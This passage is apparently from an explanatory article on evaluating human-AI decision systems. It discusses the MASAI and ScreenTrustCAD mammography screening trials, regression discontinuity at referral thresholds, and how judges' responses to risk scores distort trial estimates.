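The forecast of a 2% increase implies that one radiologist and the model would find 255 cancers, six fewer than they found in the trial. The 95% interval for the increase runs from 0% to 9%, so the forecast and the result agree as well as could be expected. The forecast and the trial also used nearly the same rule, unlike those in the other three comparisons. The researchers still conceded that a threshold chosen on past data may need recalibrating in use (Diagnostic Imaging, 2023).

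The design lets a service compare several rules on the same women, but the panel made all its decisions under the three-reader arrangement. The panel discussed 6,002 cases, more than it would have received from any two of the readers, and it could see the model's score and marks. If the model had replaced the second reader, the panel might have judged some of the same cases differently.

There is also some evidence that the panel was more sceptical of the model's flags than of radiologists'. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, report that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the model had flagged them than if a radiologist had. The panel may have demanded stronger evidence before recalling women flagged by the model, and so recalled too few of them. If so, the trial would underestimate the model's potential benefit, as the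 researchers suggest in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* Another possible explanation is that the model flagged more of the obvious cancers. Warren and colleagues' results give some support to the first explanation, since their arbitration panels recalled a smaller share of the later-diagnosed cancers that the model's arm had flagged.

### MASAI: readers who know the risk

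MASAI randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading after their mammograms had been taken. Among the first 80,020 women, AI-supported reading found 244 cancers and ordinary reading found 203. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

In earlier studies of the same version of the model, 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers received the top score of 10, compared with 85% in the trial. The earlier studies therefore gave a fairly accurate forecast of the share of cancers that would score 10, even though the number of cancers found differed from what Balta and colleagues' simulation would suggest.

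Lång and colleagues intended the model to change how people read mammograms. They expected readers who knew a woman's score to look more carefully at high-risk mammograms and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. For scores of 8 to 10, readers also saw marks on suspicious areas. A simulation that uses recorded decisions leaves out these effects, which McLaughlin and Spiess would count as part of the response effect.

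Readers were told to recall women whom the model placed in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 189 of the 490 women in this group, 136 of whom had cancer. A simulation that treated the instruction as automatic recall would have predicted about 300 more recalls.

A later analysis, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), reported a 29% increase in detection, according to Scimex's *AI-assisted mammograms pick up more cancers and reduce later diagnoses*. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main results, which cover 105,915 women, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

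| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result therefore rules out an increase of more than 20%, which was the trial's aim, but does not show that the rate fell.

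Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so every additional cancer found at screening raises it, even one that would never have caused harm. The published figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. AI-supported reading therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 but had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some may be slow-growing cancers that benefit from early treatment, and others may never have caused harm.

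### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

Random assignment makes the two groups of women alike on average, including in ways that nobody has recorded. MASAI therefore avoids the bias that PRAIM had to correct with weights and the change in screening gap that complicates the Danish result. But a randomised trial needs many participants. Even with more than 100,000 women, MASAI's estimate of interval cancers is imprecise, and the trial tested only one routing rule.

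A service that already uses a routing rule can estimate the effect of referral near the referral threshold without a trial. It can compare cases just above the threshold with cases just below it, as Palomba and colleagues describe, a method called regression discontinuity.

For example, suppose a website scores each comment on how much it needs a human moderator, and refers comments scoring at least 0.70 to moderators. The analyst takes a narrow band of scores on each side of 0.70, fits a line to the accuracy of the decisions in each band, and extends both lines to 0.70. If the line for the model's decisions reaches 78% there and the line for the moderators' decisions reaches 84%, moderators are 6 percentage points more accurate than the model on comments at the threshold. The analyst fits lines because accuracy may change with the score even within a narrow band.

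Referring a few more cases would raise accuracy if people do better than the model at the threshold, and referring fewer would raise it if the model does better. On Palomba and colleagues' artificial data, people were 35.6 points less accurate than the model at the threshold when the model kept 20% of cases, and 48.5 points more accurate when it kept 60%. The whole system was most accurate when the model kept 40% to 50%, where the estimated difference between people and the model was close to zero. If human time is also counted, the best threshold refers slightly fewer cases.

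The method assumes that human accuracy and model accuracy would each change smoothly across the threshold. Analysts can look for evidence against this assumption but can't confirm it. It fails if something other than the decision-maker also changes at the threshold, such as the time allowed for each case.

Selective labels can also distort the result in screening. If the model clears women who score below the threshold and a radiologist reads the rest, small cancers in women just below the threshold may go undetected, which makes the model's decisions look more accurate than they are. The comparison requires labels collected in the same way in simulation and deployment.

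It also needs many cases close to the threshold. With 200 comments on each side and no slope to estimate, the 95% interval for the 6-point difference would run from about −2 to 14 points. With 2,000 on each side, it would run from about 4 to 8. Screening for a rare disease requires even more cases. In MASAI, readers found 4.7 cancers per 1,000 women with scores of 8 or 9, so 2,000 women just below the limit for a second reading would include only about nine detected cancers. The Swedish service could measure the effect of a second reading on recalls near that limit, but not on cancer detection.

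Even a precise result cannot show how well people perform on the cases where they are most needed, or whether the whole system is worth its cost.

### When one case affects another

Like offline simulation, both designs assume no interference, meaning that the way a service handles one case does not affect the decision on another. Cases can interfere by competing for the same people's time or through the habits of the person deciding them.

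Raji and Liu (2025) study the effect of these habits in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. Their main example is an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release defendants before trial. The judge saw a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, for even-numbered cases and no score for odd-numbered ones. The difference between the two sets measures the effect of showing scores to a judge who sees them half the time, whereas a court that adopted the score would show it in every case.

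Raji and Liu suppose that when the score's recommendation differs from the judge's own view, the judge follows it with probability J. They then let J depend on what the judge has seen so far:

- J rises with the share of cases that come with a score, because people like to decide consistently and may ignore a source that is often absent
- J falls as the judge sees more high-risk scores, because the capacity to act on them is limited
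- J falls as the judge sees more of the score's mistakes

The effect of the score on decisions is J × ρ, where ρ is the effect if the judge always followed the score. In this invented example, following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 30 percentage points, and half of all scores are high-risk.

| How the judge responds | Effect if half the cases have scores | Effect if all cases have scores |
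|---|---|---|
| J = 0.2 + 0.4 × share of cases with a score | 0.4 × 30 = 12 points | 0.6 × 30 = 18 points |
| J = 0.5 − 0.4 × share of cases with a high-risk score | 0.4 × 30 = 12 points | 0.3 × 30 = 9 points |

The trial would give the same result for both judges. It would underestimate the effect of full use by a third for the first judge and overestimate it by a third for the second.

We don't yet know which pattern is more common. Noti and Chen's experiment fits neither formula exactly, but its participants accepted a much smaller share of the advice when they received it on every case. A trial that gave them advice on only some cases would have overestimated how often they would accept it in full use.

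Raji and Liu also replayed the Dane County data with several simulated judges. Changing how the scores were divided among the judges changed the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, and hardly at all for white men. The simulated judges' responses are assumptions, so these results show how large the error could be, but not that the original trial was wrong. The trial's researchers had tested for interference and found none. However, their test shuffled which cases had scores while keeping the share of cases with scores at half, so it could not detect a response to the share itself.

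The remedy is to randomise the decision-makers as well as the cases. Some judges would see a score in every case, some in none, and perhaps others in half of their cases. Comparing the first two groups would give the effect of full use, and the third would show whether exposure matters. Such a trial needs many judges, because with only two, an ordinary difference between them could look like an effect of the score.

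The same problem could affect MASAI. Its 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. This prevented one group from getting the better readers, but anything readers learned from the model's marks could also improve their work in the control group, which would make the trial underestimate the model's effect. The radiologists' total readings fell by only about 22%, because half the women still had ordinary double reading. If the model were used for all the women, total readings would fall by about 44%, and radiologists would work with the model in every session. The trial cannot show whether they would use the spare time to read more carefully, or rely on the model more as they got used to it.
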